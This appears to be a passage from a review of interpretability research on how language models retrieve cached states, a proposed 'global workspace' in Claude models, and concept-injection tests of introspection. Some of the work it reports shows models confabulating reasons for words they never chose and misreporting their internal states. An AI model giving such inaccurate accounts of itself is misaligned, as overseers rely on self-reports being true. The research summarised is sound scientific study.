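In one case from Dai and Fan's work, the same model appears to use both routes. They gave gemma-4-26b a written history of objects changing places, replaced the states for the last change with those from another history, and asked where the objects were. When the model answered immediately, its answers moved towards the other history in 28 to 59 per cent of questions, compared with 13 to 39 per cent for a sham replacement. It still reported the written change correctly in all 48 histories, so the replacement had not made the text unreadable. When the model reasoned in writing first, it went through the history again and undid the effect of the replacement in 38 of 39 cases.

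The immediate answers drew partly on a stored result, but the effect was modest because it overlapped with the sham figures. The written reasoning recomputed the result from the text. Reasoning could not help in the same way with identical items, because a note such as "30 so far" does not show which item it refers to. Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in counting range was zero.

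Blocking attention provides a second test. In the bill example, the model would first process all the text normally, so that later positions could store the subtotal. The experimenter would then block every layer's access to the entries for 9 and 12 during the final addition only. If the model still writes 35, it did not go back to those entries for the addition. If it doesn't write 35, the experimenter should restore access to them and block the later entries instead, because the model may need both.

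A model's claim to have chosen a secret number needs a different test, because a model that favours 7 can arrive at 7 afresh for each question. An experimenter could find two openings of equal length that lead the model to favour different numbers, then swap the cache entries for the reply in which it claims to have chosen. The experimenter would then ask varied questions, such as whether the number is even, whether it is above five and what it is. If all the answers switch to the other number, the entries held a choice that later steps used. If they stay with the original number, the model was deriving its answers from the opening each time.

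## When can the model reason with and report what it retrieves?

A later step may be able to retrieve a stored result but not use it for every purpose. For example, the result might help the model choose its next word without enabling it to answer a question about the result. Two studies published in 2026 tested for such gaps. One traced what happens to a fact about a story character once the story moves on to the next character. The other looked for a general difference between information that a model can report and reason with and information that it only uses.

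### Two codes for the same fact

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, found that a model reading a story that begins "Alice is tall. Bob is cool" records Alice's height at the words about Alice and again, in a different form, at the words about Bob. They gave Qwen3-32B 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Each character's description implied one of 15 traits, such as bravery or patience. They recorded the residual stream at the full stop of every sentence, in layer 45 of 64.

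An ordinary linear probe looks for a trait in one direction of the activations. To find several codes for the same trait, Bogdan and Lindsey trained a set of linear classifiers, which they called slots, together with a router for each character that chooses among the slots. For character e, given the residual stream h at some position, the probe computes

α = softmax(R_eᵀ h)

z_k = W_kᵀ h

p = softmax(Σ_k α_k z_k)

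Here z_k contains slot k's scores for the 15 traits, α is the weight the router gives each slot, and p is the predicted probability of each trait. The training data gave the correct traits but did not specify which slot should find them. Even so, one slot specialised in the character the text was currently describing, and another in the one described just before.

The probe identified 29.7 per cent of traits across all characters and positions with one slot, 47.0 per cent with two and 56.3 per cent with four. With eight characters, there are 36 ways to pair the character being described with itself or an earlier one. Eight of these pairs concern the current character and seven the one before. A probe that was always right about the current character and guessed the rest would score 27 per cent, and one that was also always right about the previous character would score 46 per cent. These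 scores are close to the actual results with one and two slots. Accuracy fell for characters further back, except the first, whose traits the probe could still read late in the passage.

The two codes have little in common. The correlation between the weights of the two slots was only 0.11, so the direction for "the current character is brave" doesn't help much in finding "the previous character is brave".

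The same two slots appeared when a user and an assistant took turns describing characters. Another slot picked out characters that the current speaker, whether user or assistant, had described earlier. A code like this could help a model represent an earlier passage as something the same speaker had said. Bogdan and Lindsey decoded this information but did not test whether the model uses it.

### What the model does with each code

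The researchers did test whether the model uses information about the current and previous characters, with 200 trials per task on lists of six short descriptions. In one task, the model had to say who came after Alice. The correct answer was Bob in the first version of the list and David in the second, where Alice and Carol had swapped places. The researchers copied the activations at the sentences about Bob and David from the second version into the first. These sentences were worded identically in both versions, and only the characters before them differed. The model's preference shifted from Bob towards David. Copying only the keys had more effect than copying only the values, which suggests that the model finds Bob by searching for a position marked as coming after Alice.

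Another task asked whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits. None did, but the researchers altered the activations at the word "cool" in Bob's description so that they encoded a previous character who was uncool:

Δ = 0.1 × (v_prior(uncool) − v_prior(tall))

Each v_prior is the average activation at a trait word when the preceding character has the trait in brackets. Adding Δ to the input of the MLPs made the model more likely to report a conflict, and subtracting it made the model less likely to do so. Changing the stored keys and values after the model had processed the rest of the list did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to compare the two traits while processing Bob, and later steps probably retrieve the result.

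Direct questions gave a different result. The researchers asked the model whether anyone in the list was tall, and copied in activations from a version in which Alice was tall. Copying them from Alice's sentence made the model say yes. Copying them from Bob's sentence had virtually no effect, even though a probe can read Alice's trait there. The same was true when the model had to name the tall character. In another experiment, the researchers altered the code for the previous character and asked the model to recite the whole list. It recited the original list.

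By the earlier definitions, Alice's trait is a content of the step that compares her with Bob, but the copy at Bob's sentence supplies no content to the step that answers a direct question. This finding is limited because Alice's own sentence was always available. DeLise and Cromelin's rolling-cache tests showed that some models can name a code from later entries alone once the original entry is gone. Blocking access to Alice's sentence would show whether Qwen3-32B can use the copy at Bob's sentence instead.

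Bogdan and Lindsey also tested models on sentences that encourage them to store two relations at a single word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model then had to complete a statement about what one of them prepares or consumes. A model could score 75 per cent by storing one relation for each word and guessing the other, so only scores well above that count as success. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently. Qwen3-32B barely beat chance, and much larger open models often failed. When each relation had its own sentence, most models were almost perfect.

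We don't know how the newer models succeed. They may hold both relations at "food" or put one of them at the next token. A model that reasons in writing has the easier option of restating the sentence as two sentences, which gives each relation its own position.

### Finding what a model is ready to say

The second study began with what a model can report, then looked for the internal states behind those reports. It drew on global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 to explain why people can describe and deliberate about only a little of what their brains process. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in parallel, and a person can report only what enters a small shared workspace that makes its contents available to all these processes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced on 6 July that the company's researchers had found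 something similar in its Claude models. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), takes no position on whether the models have experiences.

Gurnee and colleagues first needed a way to find out which words an activation disposes a model to say, whether or not it says them. Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures what happens after a very small change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t. The change spreads through the later layers and, by way of attention, to later positions t′. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, records how much each component of the final layer changes in response. In any one text, this matrix reflects the particular use that the text makes of a concept. To isolate the general tendency, the researchers averaged it over positions and over 1,000 text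 samples:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],  with t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W_U is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its final residual stream into scores for tokens. The lens therefore gives a ranked list of words for any layer and position. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

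Because the average includes later positions, it also includes effects that pass through the cache. A state can score highly for a word because later steps that retrieve the state tend to output that word. The samples were only 128 tokens long, so the lens does not directly measure effects over longer distances.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, a row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. These vectors outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, so combining enough of them could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The J-space part of activations accounts for less than 10 per cent of their variation. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the lens gives meaningful words from about 38 per cent of the way up the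 layers, and from about 92 per cent it mostly shows the next token.

### Exchanging one concept for another

To test whether the model uses these representations, the researchers exchanged the strengths of two J-lens vectors and left the rest of the activation alone. If V is a matrix whose two columns are the vectors for "spider" and "ant", and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse, then

c = V⁺h,  h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

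The two numbers in c are the strengths of the concepts, and σ swaps them. If "spider" has a strength of 5 and "ant" a strength of 1, they become 1 and 5. Swapping the two concepts' strengths changed Sonnet 4.5's answer to the question about legs from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions of this kind, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent for Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

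Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the two answers directly, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. This indicates that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number. If the swap of intermediate concepts had worked only because the vector for "spider" already contains some of the vector for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

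Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether representations of a concept outside J-space would work as well as those inside it. They built a representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it, and split the result into a part inside J-space and a part outside. The inside part typically accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of 90 questions, compared with 28 per cent for the much larger outside part. When the researchers prevented the outside part from affecting J-space, its success rate fell to 6 per cent. They found a similar difference in what the model reported. After it had thought of an item in some category, swapping the inside part put a new item among its five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside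 part.

One representation can also serve several purposes. Replacing the representation of "France" with that of "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries but in none of 48 for numbers. Either the model handles small numbers outside J-space, or it represents them in directions that the lens does not match to number words. So the model may be using the running total of a bill even if the lens doesn't show it.

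### Which tasks need J-space

The theory predicts that routine processing can continue without the workspace. To test this, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish without naming the language, then replaced "Spanish" with "French" at the tokens of the following question. In another test, they gave it text with lines of regular length and changed any representation of a length in the forties to one in the sixties, at every position.

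| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway | Yes | Yes |
| Give the length of a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that length | F | S |
| Continue the text with suitable line breaks | About the right column | The same column |

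The pattern in these examples was nearly the same across eight passages in the language test and eleven in the line test. The model must have information about line length to break its lines at the right place. Yet the lens showed no numbers when the model only had to continue the text, and many when it had to state the length or work out its first letter.

Neither test is conclusive about the routine tasks. The language swap covered only the question, so the model could still retrieve Spanish from the stored states of the passage, perhaps including their J-space part. The line-length swap covered every position, but J-space contained no numbers, so there was little to swap. The tests do establish that the model's explicit answers depended on J-space representations that its continuations did not need.

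In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position, except those for words the intact model was likely to write next. At the highest setting, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a text. On translation, analogies, summaries and sonnets, it did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered immediately. They suggest that a model that writes the steps down doesn't have to keep them in J-space.

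The researchers call the tasks that the model can still do without J-space "automatic" and the others "flexible", and say that one could define automatic processing as processing that does not need J-space. Under that definition, the experiments could not have come out any other way. The division is informative only to the extent that it matches an independent judgement of which tasks take deliberate thought, and the researchers concede that they cannot yet predict whether a new task will be automatic or flexible.

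### Retrieving the past instead of holding it

J-space holds little at any one time. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed about six of the words read so far at each comma, counting all the workspace layers together, and only one or two in a single layer. But when the words were related, as in a list that began with animals, the lens showed nearly all the animals after the model had read a few. These included animals it had not yet reached, so the model was probably representing the category. When the list moved on to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

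A person with such a small workspace would have to keep rehearsing the animals or lose them. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a transformer does not have to. In the brain, the same recurrent activity both processes the current situation and keeps earlier material available. A transformer processes the current situation through successive layers, and uses attention to retrieve earlier material from the sequence when it is needed. The workspace at each position can therefore be small and can change abruptly from one token to the next.

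They add that the earlier representation must come from an earlier layer, which restricts the workspace more than it may seem to. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 rose to the top of the lens's ranking at about 71 per cent of the model's depth, and 42 did so at about 79 per cent. A later position could retrieve this 42 only in the layers above. If the workspace in Opus 4.5 ends at about 92 per cent, as it does in Sonnet 4.5, little more than a tenth of the network would remain for further reasoning with that number, unless the model wrote it down. An attention head also retrieves only what its weights select, so the paper's claim that attention can retrieve "any" earlier representation is slightly too strong.

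Gurnee and colleagues compare the arrangement with activity-silent working memory. On the usual view, people remember a phone number for a few seconds because certain neurons keep firing. Activity-silent accounts hold that the brain can instead store an item in temporary changes to the connections between neurons. The neurons can then fall quiet, and a suitable cue reactivates the item. There is a mathematical link between this idea and attention, which is easiest to see without the softmax:

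Σⱼ (q·kⱼ) vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q = M q

The matrix M acts like a set of connection strengths, to which each token adds a small change, vⱼkⱼᵀ. It produces no output until a cue, the query q, arrives. Ordinary attention does not reduce to a single matrix because of the softmax, and the cache keeps every key and value separate. The cache is therefore a more dependable store than temporary changes in the brain's connections, and Gurnee and colleagues expect models to rely on it much more heavily than the brain relies on those changes.

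The comparison fits the distinction between stored context and present processing, since a cached entry that no head retrieves is like a silent trace that nothing has cued. It fails at retrieval, because reactivation in humans is supposed to bring the item back to mind, whereas an attention head in a language model can deliver information that guides, say, a line break without that information ever appearing in J-space.

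### Do successive steps form one stream?

Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the paper, including the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the version of workspace theory that it draws on. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they welcome the parallel but point to a major difference. In the brain, loops between regions sustain the contents of the workspace, while a transformer's forward pass runs in one direction only. They think two things may reduce this difference. Successive layers can carry out successive steps of a calculation, as repeated passes round a loop would, and each token the model writes becomes input to the next step, which links the model's current states to past and future ones.

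They also proposed a test based on conditioning experiments. People and animals can learn that one stimulus predicts another without being aware of the connection, if the two overlap in time. If a gap of a second or two separates them, learning seems to require awareness, presumably because the first stimulus has to stay in mind. Jack Lindsey, who co-wrote both Anthropic papers, designed an equivalent test for Claude. In each sequence, the first word determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of unrelated words in between. In preliminary results, removing J-space made the model's predictions worse at longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

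This seems to conflict with the claim that the workspace does not have to maintain anything. If attention can retrieve "violin" directly from its earlier position, the words in between should not matter. The model may carry "violin" forward in J-space from word to word. Or it may retrieve "violin" only at the end, but need a J-space representation at "violin" or at the final position to find the right word among many distractors. Removing J-space everywhere would cause failure in both cases. Removing it only at the words in between would distinguish the two explanations, because it should impair performance only if the model carries "violin" forward.

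Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, ask how much unity the evidence supports. They distinguish three claims of increasing strength:

- **Privileged set.** Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- **Privileged stream.** These representations belong together. For example, they share mechanisms, and what is already in the stream affects what enters next.
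- **Workspace in the full sense.** The stream also connects specialised modules and broadcasts its contents to all of them, as the theory says of the brain.

The researchers consider the evidence for a privileged set of representations strong. But representations for arithmetic and for creative writing, for example, could be available for report through separate mechanisms and have little effect on each other. Finding both with the J-lens would not show that they form one stream, because the lens selects whatever tends to influence later words. For the same reason, J-lens vectors have wide influence within the network partly because of how the researchers chose them.

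The most relevant evidence for a stream concerns attention heads that carry J-space contents from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues disabled the 1 per cent of heads that scored highest for this role. In the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the 25 leading words in the lens survived, compared with 86 per cent when they disabled randomly chosen heads. The model's preferred next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, against 2 per cent for the random heads. Reports of a concept that the researchers had injected at earlier positions fell from 54 to 9 per cent. These heads evidently matter more for making earlier material reportable than for ordinary prediction. Butlin and colleagues reply that the heads were selected on average scores, so each might carry only a fragment of J-space or copy it imperfectly.

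They also cite multi-step reasoning as evidence that earlier contents shape later ones. In the arithmetic example, however, 21 led to 42 and then 49 across the layers of a single forward pass, which doesn't show that successive passes form a stream. Butlin and colleagues leave open whether, if a model had experiences at all, each forward pass might have its own or the experiences might extend across many tokens. This resembles the choice between the retentional and extensional accounts of hearing a melody, and the experiments so far don't settle it.

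### How well the findings hold in another model

The third commentary is by Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internals of language models at Google DeepMind. With two colleagues, he repeated parts of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 text samples to build the lens. Nanda concludes that the core claims hold, but the individual results varied:

| Test | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Finding and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
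| Recognising the intended word behind a typing error | Replicated |
| Changing what the model reports by a swap | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind on request | Moderate success |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Planning a rhyme | Failed |
| Arithmetic in several steps | Failed |

The result for two-step questions matters most here because it removes the evidence that the model used an unspoken intermediate step. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might combine a general representation of things French with one for capital cities and answer Paris without first identifying France. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy because they used pairs, such as France and Paris, that are closely related in the model's activations. He thinks the failures on rhyme and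 arithmetic could come from experimental error or a less capable model. For now, the evidence that J-space carries intermediate steps is much stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does this mean". Nanda's team also found that the lens showed these tokens at the line break after "the drummer boy marched in line," and then showed "song" or "poem" shortly afterwards, which the original paper had not reported. Suppressing the phrases made the model worse at recognising puns and continuing rhymes, but only when the researchers suppressed them at several positions. This is consistent with the model storing its assessment of an ambiguous line in more than one place. The results are preliminary, and the team selected the prompts because the phrases were prominent in them.

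### Retrievable without being reportable

Nanda also suggests why only some information would take a widely usable form. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts at once, before later text determines which of them are needed. Many parts of the network may need "basketball", and many sportsmen's names may lead to it, so it is efficient to represent it with the same direction each time. Information that only one part of the network uses doesn't need a shared form.

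The count that controls line breaks fits this description well. The copy of Alice's trait at Bob's sentence, which seems to serve only comparisons and questions of order, may fit it too. Gurnee and colleagues note the parallel with Bogdan and Lindsey's findings, but nobody has yet shown that this copy lies outside J-space. That would be hard to show with the lens, which lists concepts without indicating how they belong together. For example, a list containing "Alice", "Bob" and "tall" would not show which of the two is tall.

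The form in which a model stores something can also depend on what its task requires. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' tests, the model read the same passage after one of two questions. When it had to predict the next word, it correctly continued in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When it had to say when the events took place, "past" appeared while it was still reading. If the question had come after the passage, the model would have had to work out the label "past" at a later position from whatever it had already stored.

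A model can easily reason with and report tense, because the verbs are still in its context. This is harder with an intermediate result that isn't written in the text. If the model stored that result only in a form that serves one routine task, later steps can keep using it for that task even though the model answers a direct question about it wrongly or not at all. A model's failure to report something is therefore poor evidence that its stored context lacks the information, or that the information isn't affecting what it writes.

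## Can a model report its earlier processing, or only its earlier text?

When a user asks a model what it was considering three sentences ago, the model can usually give a sensible answer because those sentences are still in its context. Anyone with the transcript could give the same answer. To find out whether a report draws on stored states, an experimenter has to change those states without changing the text. In concept injection, the experimenter adds a vector for a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations and then asks the model about its own state. If nothing in the conversation refers to bread, a correct report of it must depend on the altered activations.

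### What counts as an introspective report

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this use of concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He calls a report introspective if it meets four conditions. The report must be accurate, and the state it describes must cause it, so that a different state would have led to a different report. That influence must not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also represent a fact about its state instead of just turning the state into words.

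A model that calls itself a transformer meets the accuracy condition, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training. The last condition excludes a subtler case. Suppose an experimenter injects the concept "love" into a model, which makes it tend to say the word, and asks what it is thinking about. The model may begin "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and then write "love" because that has become the most likely next word, without having recognised anything. Lindsey tests only indirectly whether models meet this condition, by asking questions that the injected concept does not answer, such as whether there is an injected thought at all.

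Other definitions are looser. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a model that correctly infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks tokens, as a minimal case of introspection. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, define introspection as access to facts about oneself that do not follow from the training data, and test whether models can predict their own behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) treats it as reasoning over the model's own policy, or its tendencies to respond in certain ways. A model could satisfy these definitions without using anything it computed earlier in the conversation. Answering the question about stored context requires a report that is accurate, caused by the state it describes and not available from the text alone.

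### Detecting an injected concept

To obtain a vector for bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words:

v_bread = h(bread) − mean of h(w) over other words w

He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Meanwhile, he added the vector to the residual stream at one layer. He counted an answer as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept. Otherwise, it could have noticed that it was writing about bread and inferred that a thought about bread had been injected.

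Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded in only about 20 per cent of trials, even with the most effective strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way up the model. When Lindsey injected nothing, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent, so the gap between the two rates is real.

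A model inclined to mention bread might claim to detect a thought just so that it could mention bread. Lindsey therefore told the model that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still reported an injection in 18 per cent of 50 trials. Leaving out the explanation of the set-up had a larger effect. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised an injected concept.

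This experiment provides little evidence about earlier processing, because the vector stayed in place while the model answered, so the model could have been reporting its current state. Lindsey's next test addresses earlier processing more directly. He showed the model a sentence and injected an unrelated concept only at the positions of that sentence. He then asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to say which word it was thinking about. All the models performed well above chance on both tasks, and Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best.

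The injected concept could reach the model's answer only through the stored keys and values of the sentence, and it did not corrupt the model's reading of the text. So it was a content of the processing step in which the model named it. But the model could have answered correctly without representing the earlier processing as past, since a tendency to say the word would have been enough. Lindsey finds the result unsurprising, because some attention heads could retrieve the words while others retrieved the concept.

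### Disowning a word

Many services let a user write part of a model's reply, which is called prefilling. In the prefill test, Lindsey asked a model for the word that came to mind when it read a sentence, but filled in a random word, such as "bread", as its reply. He then asked whether it had meant to say that word. Claude models usually answered that it was an accident.

Lindsey then left the text unchanged and added the vector for bread to the activations at positions before the reply. Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, many models disowned the word less often after the injection, and the drop was largest for Opus 4 and 4.1. Injecting the concept at the later question did not have a similar effect, so the vector did not work simply by making bread prominent when the model answered.

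Since identical text leaves identical cache entries, the cache does not record who wrote "bread". The model can only judge whether it would have produced the word, either by recomputing this from the sentence or by using what it had stored about its likely reply. Lindsey's result favours the use of stored states, although he describes the two options as ends of a spectrum. The injected vector may have made bread seem a relevant topic, rather than standing for a plan to say the word. Either would make "bread" look like a natural reply.

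This experiment gives the clearest evidence of any of Lindsey's that earlier processing can be an object of present processing. Changing the stored states changed what the model wrote about its own past, as the condition of matching change requires. But the new answer was false, because the model had never chosen the word, so a model can base a report on its stored states and still be wrong about what it did.

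### Removing the injection before the question

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) separated the injection from the question completely. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. While the software built the cache for a first message and a fixed reply, they added a concept vector in layers 21 to 42. They then removed the vector and had the model process a second message, which asked whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. They began the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next token would be "yes".

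The tokens were the same with and without the injection, and the model wrote nothing while the vector was present. Any difference in the answer had to come from the keys and values stored during the first turn. The researchers tested nine concepts, including cats, love, death and programming.

With a plain description of the experiment, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. The researchers then added a document explaining how a transformer can draw on earlier states through its cache, followed by the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With these additions, the injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent.

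### Why sampled answers miss the effect

Most tests of a model score the answers it writes. To detect a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent reliably this way, by the usual statistical standards, an experimenter would need about 40,000 answers with the injection and as many without it. Reading the model's probabilities directly avoids this sampling error.

The model's answer also doesn't show what happens inside the network. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which is related to the lens that defines J-space but simpler. It applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, as though that layer were the last. Under injection, the probability of "yes" began to rise around layer 48 and came close to 100 per cent near layer 60. The last two or three layers then reduced it sharply. In the plain condition, the model's most likely answer was still "no".

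Training may have taught the model to deny having inner states. Text about AI in its training data may also have made claims to have them seem unlikely, or the model may default to "no" on an unfamiliar question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested none of these explanations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for the first explanation in another open model, Gemma 3 27B. Removing a direction in its activations that produces refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent.

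Yet the same stage of training seems to make accurate reports possible. Before it, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published a copy from each stage of training, first distinguished trials with a thought from trials without one after it was trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Such training apparently taught the models to say "no" when there was no thought to detect, but also made them say it too often when there was one.

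### What the wording of the prompt changes

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four descriptions of the intervention with six choices of background text. They scored each combination by balanced accuracy:

accuracy = ½ [P(yes | injection) + P(no | no injection)]

A model that always outputs "no" scores 50 per cent. The table gives the results for three models when the prompt included the true statement that the experimenter injects concepts into activations.

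| Model | No document (per cent) | Document on introspection (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1 | 69.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55 | 88.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2 | 37.9 |

The document made Llama worse, and it reported an injection in 97 per cent of trials without one. In Qwen2.5-72B, documents on other subjects, such as gardening, helped too. Explaining the mechanism is therefore not a general way to bring out the ability.

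The smaller Qwen model did best, at 84 per cent, when the prompt asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient "right now" and the background text was meaningless Latin filler, so accurate descriptions were not the most effective either. But this question is easier, because if bread is still active in the model's present processing, "yes" is correct even if nothing represents an earlier event. The question about the previous message is therefore the better test of whether an earlier event is an object of the model's present processing.

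Even the answers to that question don't show that the model knows what kind of event took place. When the prompt contained the false claim that the experimenter had retrained the model's weights to favour a concept, the smaller Qwen model did about as well as with the true description, and with the document on introspection it did better, at 84 per cent. It seems to have detected a disturbance and agreed with whatever account of it was in the prompt.

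### Detecting that something happened, but not what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, argue that detection works this way. They repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Among coherent answers, Qwen detected up to 53.9 per cent of injections, depending on the layer, and Llama up to 31.7 per cent. The models named the right concept in at most 13.9 and 12.9 per cent of cases, respectively. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, although there were only 30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

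The wrong guesses show that the models had little information about the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. Even with "apple" excluded, Qwen's guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, as "cake" is to "bread".

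Three further experiments separated detection from identification:

- The researchers replaced the model's initial "Ok" with the name of the concept. In Qwen, this raised correct identification by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by at most 11.4.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the user's message instead of continuing it through the answer. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but it mentioned the concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers.
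- They measured where in Qwen's answer the guess appeared. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Right ones came after about 15 words for an injection at layer 20 and about 43 for one at layer 35.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects an anomaly and then guesses which concept was injected. The guess is sometimes right because the injected vector keeps pushing the model towards the concept as it writes. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 account of human introspection, in which people notice something about their own processing and then make up an explanation for it.

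Macar and colleagues found a mechanism in Gemma that fits this division. Features they call gates promote the answer "no" by default. Other features, in the layers just above the injection, respond to it and suppress the gates. When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. The model's accuracy at naming the concept when forced to guess fell much less, from 57.7 to 46.2 per cent.

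### Is this an object without its content?

A model that reports an injected thought but guesses "apple" resembles case (b) of the bill, in which the model writes that it worked out a total but cannot recover the number. The earlier processing would be an object of the model's present processing, but the injected concept would not be a content of it.

The comparison holds only if the model represents something as earlier. Lederman and Mahowald's experiments don't establish this, since even in the shortened version the injection was also applied to the question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' design does put the injection in the past, but a "yes" from the model could mean only that something is odd now.

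Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, required a more specific answer. They gave the model a list of ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked it to give the altered word's label or answer "none". Guessing among the ten words would be right 10 per cent of the time.

| Model | Correct position after an injection (per cent) | Correct "none" without one (per cent) |
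|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 62.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0 | 87.8 |

These figures overstate the general ability, because Zou and colleagues kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials. The vectors they added were also three to six times as long as the original activations, which makes the altered states highly unnatural.

The mechanism is more informative than the success rates. Thirty-two attention heads in the middle layers largely controlled whether a model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer largely controlled which position it named. The researchers set the middle-layer heads' outputs to those from an injection at one word, and the later heads' outputs to those from an injection at another. The models named the word used for the later heads in 38 to 40 per cent of trials and the other word in 3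 to 5 per cent. Changing the information about where the injection had been changed the answer, so that information was a content of the report. A particular earlier computation can therefore be an object of present processing, at least in the sense that the model can pick it out by its position.

But detection does depend on the concept, even though the resulting report doesn't. When Zou and colleagues replaced the concept vectors with random ones of the same length, the models found the right position in only 0 to 7 per cent of trials, and Lindsey also found random vectors less effective. According to Macar and colleagues, different concepts in Gemma activate different features, which then act on the same gates.

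The concept can also remain in the stored states without appearing in the report. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen model a shuffled, numbered list of the nine concepts and asked which one they had injected in the first turn. They used the logit lens to read its answers two layers from the end. In the best condition, injected and predicted concepts shared 1.66 bits of mutual information, out of a maximum of log₂ 9, or 3.17. The lens showed the right number 99.9 per cent of the time for programming and 89 per cent for death, but never for cats or bread. Detection in this condition was no better than chance. The concept could therefore guide the choice of number even though the model did not reliably report an injection. This is closer to case (a), a content without its object.

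Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the injected concept persists, not that the detection mechanism has access to it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. The two findings are compatible, since the step that produces the answer "yes" seems to use the presence of a disturbance, while the step that picks from a list can use the concept.

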